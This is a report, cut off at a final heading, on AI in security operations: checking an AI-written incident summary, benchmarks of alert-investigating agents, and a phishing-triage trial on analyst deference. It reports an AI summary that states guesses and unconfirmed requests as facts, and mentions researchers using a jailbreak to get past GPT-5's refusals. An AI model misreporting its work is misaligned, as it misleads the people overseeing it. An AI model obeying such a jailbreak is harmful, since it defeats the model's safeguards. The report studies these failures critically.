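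Suppose the payroll clerk's case from earlier turns out to be a real attack, and the investigator leaves these notes:

1. 03:00. Alert: login to the clerk's account from Brazil with the correct password.
2. 08:40. Emailed the clerk. Reply from her account: she is travelling and the login was hers.
3. 09:05. Phoned the clerk. She is in Leeds and sent no reply. Suspended the account.
4. 09:20. She may have typed her password into a phishing page last week. Not confirmed.
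5. 09:45. Found a rule, created at 03:10, that forwards her mail to an outside address. It sent 14 messages before the mail filter began to block them at 05:30.
6. 10:15. Searched the payroll system's log for downloads by her account. Found none. The log starts at 06:00.
7. 10:30. Asked IT to delete the forwarding rule and end any open sessions.
8. 11:00. Reset her password and restored her access.

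An AI model produces this summary:

"An attacker phished a payroll clerk's password and logged in to her account from Brazil. The mail filter blocked the attacker's attempt to forward her mail, and the attacker did not download any payroll data. The team suspended the account, deleted the forwarding rule, reset the password and restored access."

It is clear, calm and about the right length. Half of its claims fail the check.

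| Claim | Note | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker phished the password | 4 | A guess presented as fact |
| The attacker logged in from Brazil | 1, 3 | Supported |
| The filter blocked the forwarding | 5 | Wrong: 14 messages had already gone |
| The attacker downloaded no payroll data | 6 | Too strong: there is no log for the first three hours |
| The team suspended the account | 3 | Supported |
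| The team deleted the forwarding rule | 7 | A request presented as a completed action |
| The team reset the password | 8 | Supported |
| The team restored access | 8 | Supported |

By DeepFaith's measure, the summary scores 4 out of 8, or 0.5, and the model would have to try again. Deleting the four bad claims would raise the score to a perfect 1, but the summary would no longer mention the stolen mail. The checker therefore also has to read the notes for anything the summary leaves out.

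When she does, she notices the false reply in note 2. It shows that the attacker could send mail as the clerk, so colleagues may have received other messages they believed were hers. The summary also omits the open sessions in note 7. In some systems an attacker can stay logged in after a password change, and nobody has confirmed that IT ended the sessions.

The last stage reveals gaps in the investigation itself. The cause is still unknown, and if it was a phishing page, other employees may have visited it too. The scope is also unknown, because nobody has searched for logins to other accounts from the same Brazilian address. The severity depends on what was in the 14 messages, which nobody has read. Rewording the summary can't fill these gaps, so the checker should send the case back to the investigator.

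If the summary has to go out before that work is finished, an honest version might read:

"An attacker logged in to a payroll clerk's account from Brazil at 3 a.m. on Tuesday with her correct password. We do not know how the attacker got it. The attacker forwarded 14 of her emails, which we have not yet reviewed, to an outside address and answered our enquiry in her name. We found no downloads of payroll data after 6 a.m., but have no log for the three hours before that. We suspended the account, reset the password and restored her access. IT has not yet confirmed that it has deleted the forwarding rule and ended any open sessions. We still need to check other accounts for logins from the same IP address."

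This is much longer than the two or three sentences in Google's prompt. A strict length limit tends to remove qualifications like these, so a team that wants short summaries should prioritise stating what it doesn't know over giving background.

A full check may take longer than the minute that editing appeared to save in Google's experiment. It is worth the time for a serious incident, because lawyers or customers may rely on the text. For a routine case of coin mining on a test machine, a team might reasonably check only the claims about cause, scope, severity and remediation. If even that takes longer than writing the summary by hand, the AI draft is worth using only if it is better written.

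### Who should check the summary

The investigator is usually the best person to correct the draft. She remembers that IT never replied, and would probably notice the word "deleted" at once. The analysts in Google's study checked drafts about cases that were new to them, and some expected to find errors more easily in their own cases. Kramer and colleagues did not test this.

Investigators can also overlook mistakes because they know the case. One who knows about the 14 messages may read "blocked" and fill in the missing detail from memory, but a reader with only the summary would be misled. For incidents with legal or financial consequences, a second analyst who has not worked on the case should check the summary's claims using only the case file. That analyst needs enough experience to know, for instance, why it matters that a first stage ran. A proofreader without security training would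 have missed most of the errors that Google's analysts caught.

One participant in the Google study valued writing summaries because it forced them to step back and confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions. An analyst who only edits an AI draft may skip that step. To keep it, the analyst can write one line each on cause, scope, severity and remediation before opening the draft. This may also protect against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and look less hard for evidence against it.

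### Using AI to review reports

A team might also ask a model to review the finished text. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) describes MESSALA, a system built by Panasonic researchers to do this for reports on security alerts. The researchers reviewed 13 published guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a report good, then turned the answers into a checklist, with questions such as whether the report gives evidence for each observation and explains the cause of the alert.

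MESSALA uses the checklist in two ways. One model call gives the report a quick score on each question. Another breaks each question into points specific to the report. If a report attributes odd traffic to maintenance work, for example, the system looks for a description of the work and checks that the times match. It then combines the two assessments into a score from 1 to 5 and written feedback.

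Okada and colleagues compared these scores with those of experienced practitioners on 50 reports, 40 real and 10 AI-generated. The correlation was 0.60 with GPT-4o, 0.64 with GPT-4.1 and 0.66 with GPT-4.1 mini, but only 0.38 with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. A correlation of 1 would mean that MESSALA and the practitioners ranked everything in the same order.

A simple prompt with the same checklist did nearly as well on this measure, at 0.63 with GPT-4.1, but its scores were too generous. They typically differed from the practitioners' scores by 1.27 points on a five-point scale. MESSALA's scores were closer, but still typically differed by 0.88 points.

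The more revealing test used 44 reports in which the researchers had planted defects, such as a conclusion with its reasons deleted. Okada and colleagues report that MESSALA identified 86.4% of the defects, but that figure includes partial matches. It clearly identified 29 (66%), partly identified nine and missed six. The simple prompt clearly identified 16, partly identified 15 and missed 13.

In one of these reports, the writer dismissed unusual traffic as a false alarm because the business used that connection. Feedback from the simple prompt accepted this explanation, but MESSALA's feedback noted that the report did not explain how the strange content of the traffic fitted normal business use. A good human reviewer would raise the same objection, though many busy ones might not.

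The test did not count unfounded criticisms, which also take up an analyst's time. Three experienced practitioners rated MESSALA's feedback as more useful than the simple prompt's (4.0 against 3.0 out of 5) but slightly less accurate (3.67 against 4.0), and one thought it overemphasised minor issues. With GPT-4.1 mini, MESSALA costs about four cents and takes just over three minutes per report, so a team could afford to run it on every report and ignore some of the comments.

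MESSALA has access only to the report, though, not to the logs or case notes. Given the summary of the clerk's case, it could generate a question about how the team knew that the attacker had phished the password, but it could not detect that 14 messages had left the company. A false statement with a convincing explanation might also score well. All 40 real reports concluded that the alert was harmless, so the study provides little evidence of how MESSALA would handle a report on a confirmed attack. A SOC could use such a tool to send reports back to their writers when reasons are missing, but an analyst would still have to compare the claims with the case file.

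## Using AI to investigate an alert, and where its reasoning fails

In Google's study of incident summaries, analysts gathered the evidence before the model started writing. But an agent that investigates an alert gathers the evidence itself, so it can make mistakes long before there is a file for anyone to check.

### How an agent investigates

In an AI agent, the language model chooses the searches and a separate program runs them. The program sends the model the alert, instructions and a list of available searches. The model returns a search, the program runs it in the SIEM and sends back the results, and the model uses everything so far to choose the next step. This continues until the model gives a verdict or reaches a limit on the number of searches. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, short for "reason and act", because the model writes down its reasoning before each action.

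In the payroll clerk's case, an investigation might go like this:

1. The agent reads the alert, which gives the clerk's account, the Brazilian address and the time of the login, 3 a.m. on Tuesday.
2. It searches for the account's logins over the past three months.
3. It reads the result. Every earlier login came from Britain, the latest on Friday afternoon.
4. That fits an attack, but it also fits a holiday that began at the weekend. The agent searches again, this time for changes to the account's mail settings since 3 a.m.
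5. It finds a rule, created at 3.10 a.m., that forwards her mail to an outside address. It stops, gives a verdict of malicious and escalates the alert.

The fourth step could easily go wrong. If the mail system records changes under the clerk's email address but the agent searches for her login name, the SIEM returns no records even though the rule exists. An experienced analyst might suspect that the search was wrong, but the agent may conclude that nobody changed her settings and close the alert with a well-written note about a holiday.

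Search results can also be too long for a model to read at once. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built an agent that splits long results into pieces and has a model summarise them before the investigation continues. Without this step, GPT-4o exceeded its input limit in 11 of 25 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. GPT-5, which can read more at once, never did. Summarising lets the investigation continue, but it can also introduce the kinds of error found in incident summaries partway through, and these can affect every later search.

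Attackers write some of the text an agent reads, such as email subjects and web requests, and can use it to try to mislead the model.

### Five methods, one set of alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* uses a test called ALERT-BENCH to show in detail how agents fail when investigating alerts. The researchers replayed four days of logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from harmless activity. For each alert, the agent could look up related alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period and look for unusual patterns, but had to choose which of these to do.

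The paper is from October 2026, but its main comparison used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The researchers ran five common methods on every alert, with the same model and search tools.

| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Most searches allowed | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and answers in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
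| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other figures in the paper.

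Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, missed the fewest attacks, and nearly everything it escalated was a real attack. It was also the cheapest, using about 5,000 tokens per alert (tokens are the word fragments that models process and vendors charge for). Self-Consistency used 28,000, and Chain-of-Verification, which missed the most attacks, used 33,000.

The methods differ in several ways, so these results don't prove that extra computation does harm, and the researchers don't claim it does. But a buyer has no reason to assume that an agent that works longer on each alert will investigate it better.

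Between them, the five methods escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but all five agreed on escalating only 32. Whether an attack was escalated therefore depended heavily on how the method organised its investigation. The researchers read the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations to find out what went wrong.

### Treating an empty search as proof of safety

ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. The gap was similar for Self-Refine (96.2% against 37.6%) and Direct-Prompt (80.0% against 27.6%).

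A search can come back empty because nothing happened, or because the agent used the wrong name, looked at the wrong hour or searched a log that doesn't record that kind of event. None of the five methods included a check on whether the agent had searched enough of the right places before it closed an alert.

This habit is hard to spot because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records correctly closed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly closed 211 attack alerts, so about 82% of these closures were right. Attacks are much rarer in daily use, so that share would be far higher and overall accuracy would hide the problem.

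More searching didn't solve the problem, partly because each extra search might also find nothing. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

This is an association, and some alerts that leave few traces may be hard to judge for other reasons. But one comparison suggests that the searches matter. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which helps explain why it missed more attacks overall.

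### When a model reviews its own verdict

Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, changed the verdict in 95 investigations. It corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong.

Self-Refine mostly made the model more likely to treat alerts as attacks, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. With Chain-of-Verification, the model mostly reversed decisions to escalate, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. Missing those attacks is much worse for a SOC than the extra false alarms.

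Self-Refine had retrieved no new records in 74 of its 95 reversals. The model reread the same material, along with its own earlier reasoning, and interpreted the material differently. So if a vendor says its agent double-checks every verdict, it is useful to ask what new evidence the second check collects.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o up to three attempts at each question, with a retry only when the scoring system marked the previous attempt as failed. GPT-4o's average score was 0.563 whether it simply tried again or first wrote a critique of the failed attempt. Two smaller models scored slightly higher with the critique. All of these retries relied on a scoring system to identify wrong answers, and a SOC has no such system for a new alert.

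### Closing an alert on less evidence

The five methods ran roughly the same number of searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. It would make sense for an agent to search harder before closing an alert, because a wrong closure is less likely to be noticed than a wrong escalation.

Four of the five methods had less evidence when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing and 1.24 before escalating. The averages were 2.84 and 3.66 for Self-Consistency, and 1.68 and 2.55 for Chain-of-Verification.

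The interns Kersten and colleagues observed also stopped early on many alerts, but often for a sound reason, such as a failed web request. A search that finds nothing does not justify an agent stopping early.

### AIDA, a proposed remedy

The same researchers designed a system called AIDA to counter these three failures. It divides the work among three roles, each played by a language model with its own instructions.

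The investigator chooses the searches, up to five at a time. An ordinary program runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. After searching, the investigator must commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it. The challenger receives the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, so it is less likely to adopt the same assumptions. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for important evidence that is missing.

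The judge can then escalate the case only if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can close the case only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation was thorough enough to justify stopping. Otherwise, it can send the case back with a list of what to look for, up to a total of three rounds.

One alert in the test concerned a mail login by the user rebecca.blake. The investigator found seven successful logins from one internal address in three minutes, decided that a script was using her account, and proposed to escalate with 95% confidence. The challenger pointed out that there were no failed or external logins, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert.

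On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five earlier methods. This gives analysts more alerts to review, but 18.0% of the sample were attacks, and 218 of the 230 escalations were correct. AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds per alert, so 10,000 alerts a day would cost roughly $1,090.

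#### Which part of AIDA helps

The researchers removed roles one at a time and tested the result on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks.

| Roles | Precision | Recall | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 90.9% | 92.6% | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 85.0% | 94.4% | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 92.9% | 96.3% | 15,383 |
| All three | 98.0% | 92.6% | 36,988 |

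The investigator alone caught as many attacks as the full system while using less than a fifth of the tokens. Most of the drop in missed attacks therefore seems to come from how AIDA sets up the investigator. The challenger and judge mainly reduced false alarms. In the full test, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the investigator had recommended escalating.

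The investigator is instructed to treat closing an alert as the decision with more at stake, to try different search terms and time windows when it finds little, and not to take a lack of related events as a sign of safety. Only ten of AIDA's 225 attack investigations had a search come back empty, compared with 97 to 208 for each of the earlier methods. The experiments don't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the clearer search records. Either would be cheap for a team to copy, so it makes sense to try them before paying for two more model roles.

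The ablation also gives some support for using a separate judge. When the challenger had the final say, false alarms rose from one to nine. The difference between the full system and the version without a challenger was too small to distinguish from chance.

### How far the ALERT-BENCH results apply

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an attacker scanning a website for hidden folders or weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites. This is reconnaissance, which attackers do before a break-in, but often no break-in follows. The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied routinely closed alerts about failed attempts, so it might have closed many of the alerts counted here as missed attacks.

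The mix of alerts in the sample also makes the task easier than it looks. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, better than AIDA on both measures. Only someone who already knew the answers could have written that filter, and the agents didn't know them. Still, a high score on this sample mainly shows that a system recognises web scanning.

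AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not involve web scanning. Three of those four involved scans for network services. The fourth was one of two cases in which the attacker gained administrator rights on a computer, arguably the most serious event in the sample. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they matter more to a SOC than another hundred web scans. Some of AIDA's misses may have been unavoidable, because three of the seven attack alerts it missed had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

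The researchers also designed AIDA after studying failures on these same alerts. They adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts, but these came from the same recording. Some instructions deal specifically with scanning, for example by telling the investigator that the alert itself may contain the only sign of a scan.

The paper also tests AIDA, without further changes, on a second recording with a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. Among 337 alerts, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks and raised two false alarms. That is encouraging, but with only 20 attacks, the true recall could plausibly be from about 76% to 99%. The paper gives no results for the other five methods on that recording, and both recordings come from the same family of datasets.

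False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use than the test suggests. AIDA escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. At the 0.01% base rate cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, that error rate would produce roughly 117 false escalations for every real attack. This estimate is rough because ALERT-BENCH also counts scanning as an attack.

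AIDA's performance also depends on the model it uses. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, AIDA matched its GPT-4.1 results on the 300-alert set. With the much larger GPT-OSS 120B it missed 39% of attacks, and with Llama 3.1 8B it missed 91%. A team that changes the model inside its agent should treat the agent as a new, untested system.

### Four other tests of security reasoning

Other researchers have tested different parts of the job. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about malware logs and published threat reports. Wu and colleagues had agents search a fictional company's logs for a particular fact about an attack. Jajodia and colleagues built SIABench from cases used to train junior analysts. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) tested a system of several agents on alerts from working SOCs.

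| Test | What the AI receives | What earns credit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | The log or report it needs, with a list of possible answers | Choosing every correct answer and no others | 34% on malware, 53% on threat reports |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A starting point and 57 searchable log tables | The right answer, or part of the trail towards it | 0.606 out of 1 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
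| SIABench, full cases | Files from a real type of attack and a series of questions | Answering every question in a case | 8 of 25 cases (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| CORTEX | An alert and tools for looking up logs and users | Agreeing with the recorded outcome | F1 of 0.78 |

None of these best results comes from a model released in 2026. The scores are not comparable because the tasks and marking differ so much.

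#### CyberSOCEval

CyberSOCEval tests expert reading. All the evidence is in the input, so the model never has to decide where to look. The questions are hard, and a model that picks only three of a question's four correct answers gets no credit. Random guessing would score about 0.6% on the malware questions and 1.7% on the threat report questions.

Deason and colleagues acknowledge that real work, unlike their multiple-choice test, requires free-form answers and a decision about when to act. They advise against reading the scores as predictions of how a model would perform in a particular SOC. Microsoft (2025) also criticises multiple-choice security tests as open to guesswork, but that criticism has little force here because a guesser would score badly.

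Models that spend extra time reasoning gained less on CyberSOCEval than they do in mathematics or programming. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers hadn't trained them to reason about security evidence. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers still wanted to test GPT-5 and Claude 4. Microsoft staff found a bug in the malware test, and the corrected results came out in late 2025, so earlier scores on that test may not be comparable with later ones.

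#### ExCyTIn-Bench

ExCyTIn-Bench comes closer to an investigation. Wu and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and wrote questions that link two alerts in the same attack. An agent might start from a suspicious login and have to find the identifier of another account involved later in the attack. The agent isn't given the layout of the database tables, so it has to explore them by writing its own queries, within a limit of 25 turns.

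A correct answer scores 1. Otherwise, the agent earns partial credit for each step of the trail that appears in its answer:

partial score = sum of 0.4ᵏ over the steps found

Here k is the number of steps between that finding and the final answer. Finding only the last clue before the answer earns 0.4, and finding only the one before that earns 0.16. Claude Opus 4.5's average of 0.606 therefore doesn't mean it answered 61% of the questions correctly.

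Every question is about an attack that took place, so an agent never has to conclude that nothing happened. The agent can also use alerts that the company's security tools had already raised. When Wu and colleagues removed those alerts and left only the raw logs, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alerts, it scored 0.459. An attack that existing tools miss is therefore likely to be harder for the agent to investigate.

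In this test, scores rose as the limit increased from 5 to 15 turns, then levelled off. Extra searches were more useful here than in ALERT-BENCH, possibly because an agent looking for a specific fact can tell when it hasn't found it yet, while an agent deciding whether an alert is harmless can stop at any time with a plausible answer.

#### SIABench

One of SIABench's two parts consists of larger investigations, in which an agent examines files such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory and answers about nine questions per case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per case but got every answer right in only 8 of 25 cases. GPT-5 averaged 81% and did so in only five.

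Small error rates add up over a long investigation. If each of nine answers independently had an 82% chance of being right, an agent would complete about one case in six. Sonnet 4.5 completed nearly one in three, probably because errors tend to cluster. Jajodia and colleagues found that an early failure often led to wrong answers on later questions that depended on it. An agent that never extracts a malicious attachment, for example, can't determine what it does.

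The type of failure has also changed. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on less than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. GPT-5 fails less often, but almost all its failures are wrong answers, and a confident wrong answer is much harder for a reviewer to spot than an agent giving up.

GPT-5 also refused some tasks because they appeared to break its usage policy. The researchers got round this with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. A SOC shouldn't rely on jailbreaks, so its results could be worse than the published ones if the model refuses to analyse malware.

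The other part of SIABench tests triage on 135 alerts, 55 true positives and 80 false positives. Jajodia and colleagues tested four models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and describe their overall performance as strong. But this test supplies the relevant network traffic with each alert, so the agents had little chance to make the most damaging mistake seen in ALERT-BENCH, which was trusting a search that returned no results.

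#### CORTEX

CORTEX is a system rather than a public test of models. One agent sorts each alert by type, others follow a set procedure for that type, and a final agent writes the report. The procedure for "impossible traveller" alerts uses a threshold of 500 miles between logins. If any procedure results in a decision to escalate, the system escalates the alert.

Wei and colleagues compared it with a single agent that had the same tools. They report F1, a combined measure of precision and recall:

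F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

CORTEX achieved an F1 score of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for the single agent. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The reported false-positive rate was 14.2% for CORTEX and 24.9% for the single agent. CORTEX also used nearly six times as many tokens and took two and a half minutes per alert, compared with 45 seconds.

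The alerts and analyst records come from production environments, which is an advantage over simulated attacks. But the main results don't list recall, so a reader can't tell how many attacks the system missed. The false-positive figure is also hard to interpret, because Wei and colleagues say they calculated it on alerts the system judged not to need action, which isn't what the term normally means. As with AIDA, the benefit may not come from having several agents. CORTEX followed detailed procedures for each type of alert, which might have helped a single agent too.

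### Whether stronger models have closed the gap

Stronger models are much better at finding facts about a known attack. On ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4.1, the model in the main ALERT-BENCH study, scores 0.338. SC Media reported an earlier best score of 56.2% for GPT-5, and Wu and colleagues now report 0.582 for GPT-5.1 and 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5. On SIABench, GPT-4o fully solved three cases and Sonnet 4.5 solved eight. A current model would probably write better searches than GPT-4.1 did and less often find nothing.

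It is less clear whether a current model would draw the right conclusion from an empty search. ALERT-BENCH tested the five original methods only with GPT-4.1, so its 40.4% is a result for that model and those alerts, not an estimate for 2026 products. AIDA's results suggest that instructions and set-up can greatly reduce missed attacks without a newer model, at least for web scanning.

This report has only one result for leading 2026 models on open-ended investigation, and it is poor. Simbian, a company that sells AI agents to security teams, built the Cyber Defense Benchmark from records of real attack techniques. A model gets the logs and has to find the attacker's actions, using a simple ReAct loop. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models in the published comparison, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on average it correctly identified only 3.8% of the malicious events. It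 found three times as many as Gemini 3 Flash, at roughly 100 times the cost.

Hunting through logs for every trace of an attack is harder than judging one alert, so the 3.8% figure doesn't measure how well a model triages alerts. Simbian has a commercial interest in showing that a model needs more than a simple loop around it. Models released since Opus 4.6 may do better.

High scores on other security tasks don't show whether a model can investigate alerts reliably. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) measures how well models find and repair security bugs in software, and GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon both scored about 78% on it in November 2026. A model repairing software can often run the program to see whether the fault is gone, but an agent that closes the alert on the clerk's login gets no such feedback. Its report will look complete even if it searched under the wrong name.

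## What analysts catch when they review an AI's verdict

Suppose the agent in the clerk's case searches under the wrong name, finds nothing and drafts a note closing the alert as harmless. An analyst must decide whether to approve the note. Whether she notices the mistake depends partly on automation bias, her readiness to accept a machine's answer.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models use security scanners, summarises earlier research on two kinds of human error: following a tool's wrong advice (commission) and missing a problem because the tool did not flag it (omission). A wrong "harmless" verdict can cause both, because it is bad advice and gives the analyst no reason to look further.

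### Microsoft's randomised trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious into malicious and harmless. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product. The paper does not name the language model behind the agent.

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each to judge 25 emails. They could open a folder for each email with screenshots, the message text, its links and images of the pages behind them. Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups:

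- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The verdict-shown group (56) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, along with each verdict and a short explanation.
- The reordered group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the verdict-shown group, but with no verdicts and no mention of AI.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes for analysts to catch. For ten of the malicious emails, he made a second version with a "harmless" verdict and an explanation taken from a similar harmless email. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a real one. He also created five wrong "malicious" verdicts.

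In each queue, the agent correctly labelled four emails "malicious" and 19 "harmless". It also labelled one harmless email "malicious" and one malicious email "harmless". Its precision and recall were therefore both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. The analysts' pay depended on both speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

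### Where the time saving came from

The paper's main claim is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This assumes that they review only the emails the agent calls malicious. The product works that way, closing the others itself. The analysts in the trial judged the whole queue, and Bono then calculated the rate from their results on the flagged part:

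malicious emails found per minute = agent's precision × share of its correct "malicious" verdicts that analysts confirm ÷ average minutes per flagged email

This formula leaves out the agent's recall, so an agent that flagged only the most obvious half of the malicious emails could score as well as one that flagged them all. The result measures how productively analysts spend their time, but not how many attacks get through.

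The 6.5 figure is also based on the agent making no mistakes, because it made none on the 93 emails. Only 11 of those were malicious, so true recall could be as low as about 72% despite the perfect score. At the 80% precision that Microsoft measures internally, the gain falls to 5.0 times. If a fifth of reported emails are malicious, rather than the 12% in Microsoft's sample, it falls to 3.1.

Most of the gain came from removing the emails that the agent judged harmless. Bono estimated this share by applying the same calculation to the reordered group, who had no verdicts. The share is 78–87% in his table, depending on the scenario, but 79–84% in his text. The verdicts and explanations accounted for the rest of the gain.

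### Which mistakes the analysts caught

The table shows how often analysts misjudged each type of email. The control group judged the same types of email without seeing a verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | Verdict shown | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Calling the email harmless | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Calling the email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | Calling the email malicious | 14% | 35% |
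| "Harmless", wrong | Calling the email harmless | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of the control group. Each analyst had one such email, so these figures represent roughly 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The samples are small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points, but even a 12-point gap would matter to a SOC.

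Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no statistically significant difference to how often analysts made mistakes. Bono concludes that analysts were not accepting these verdicts without checking them, noting that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. But more than half of them still accepted the wrong verdict. The control group did nearly as badly unaided, so these emails were probably hard to judge. The trial was also too small to rule out an increase in mistakes of up to 25 points.

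Some of the deference was reasonable. Before they started, Bono told the analysts in the verdict-shown group that about 95% of "harmless" verdicts and 80% of "malicious" ones were correct, which was exactly true of their queues. Anyone who believes that should want stronger evidence before overruling a "harmless" verdict. Seeing correct "harmless" verdicts also cut false alarms from 35% to 14%. Deferring made sense under the trial's points system too, because it penalised a missed attack only four times as heavily as a false alarm. Analysts who saw the verdicts would have averaged about 18.5 points on the 20 emails labelled harmless, compared with 15.7 for the control group.

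Real mistakes may be harder to catch than Bono's artificial ones, because an agent is more likely to go wrong on emails that would also confuse a person. But they may also be easier to catch, since an agent's explanation for a wrong verdict may contain a visible error, whereas Bono made sure that the borrowed explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails. The verdict-shown group also reached these emails after the flagged ones, when they may have been more tired.

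Analysts with less than a year's experience found 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono suggests that this is because junior staff handle more reported phishing in their daily work. Recent practice may therefore matter more than seniority when choosing who reviews the AI's verdicts on phishing.

### Whether to review "harmless" verdicts

Bono concludes that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails that the agent judges harmless, because the analysts will probably agree with it. A larger example lets us test this advice.

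If 118 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, and the agent has precision and recall of 80%, it flags 118 emails, 94 of them correctly. It closes the other 882, about 24 of which are malicious.

The time needed to review those 882 emails can be estimated from Bono's averages for harmless emails, which are 1.8 when analysts see the verdict and 2.4 when they do not. The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they must be minutes. They add up to roughly the paper's totals of 50.5 and 56.9 for a queue of 25 emails, and nobody could open and judge 25 folders of evidence in under a minute.

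| Review of the 882 closed emails | Malicious emails found, of 24 | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the verdict shown | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| With the verdict hidden | 20 | 300 | 35 |

Reviewing the 118 flagged emails would take about five and a half hours and find 83 malicious ones, or about 15 an hour. Reviewing the closed emails would find roughly one malicious email every two hours. Bono is right that a team with limited time should start with the flagged emails.

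But his results show only that reviewing the rest is a weak check when analysts can see the verdict. With the verdict hidden, analysts would find seven more malicious emails for nine more hours of work, and would spend slightly less time per malicious email found. The main disadvantage is 180 more false alarms. Leaving aside the extra hours, hiding the verdict is worthwhile if one missed attack does more harm than about 26 false alarms. A false alarm might delay a newsletter and take up a few minutes of a colleague's time, while a phishing email that reaches the payroll clerk could give an attacker her password to the payroll system. Many teams would probably accept the extra false alarms for staff with access to money or sensitive systems.

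Bono also says the results suggest that the productivity gains don't reduce protection. With an agent at 80% precision and recall, and nobody reviewing its closures, analysts and agent together found 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group working alone. After adjustment for experience, the estimated loss was four points and not statistically significant. However, one of the paper's research questions was whether recall would stay within about three points of manual work, and a trial of this size can't establish that it did. In the example, the unadjusted figures mean that about ten more malicious emails get through in exchange for saving some 33 hours, which may be a worthwhile trade.

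The numbers in the table are probably optimistic. A fifth of the emails in the trial were malicious, but only about one in 37 of the closed emails would be, and people tend to miss more when they are looking for something rare. Real attacks are also far rarer among most other types of alert, so reviewing every closure would take many more hours per attack found. Whether AI may close such alerts without approval is a separate decision, but it should not rest on the assumption that a reviewer who sees the verdict would have caught most of the mistakes.

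### Which verdicts analysts overrule at work

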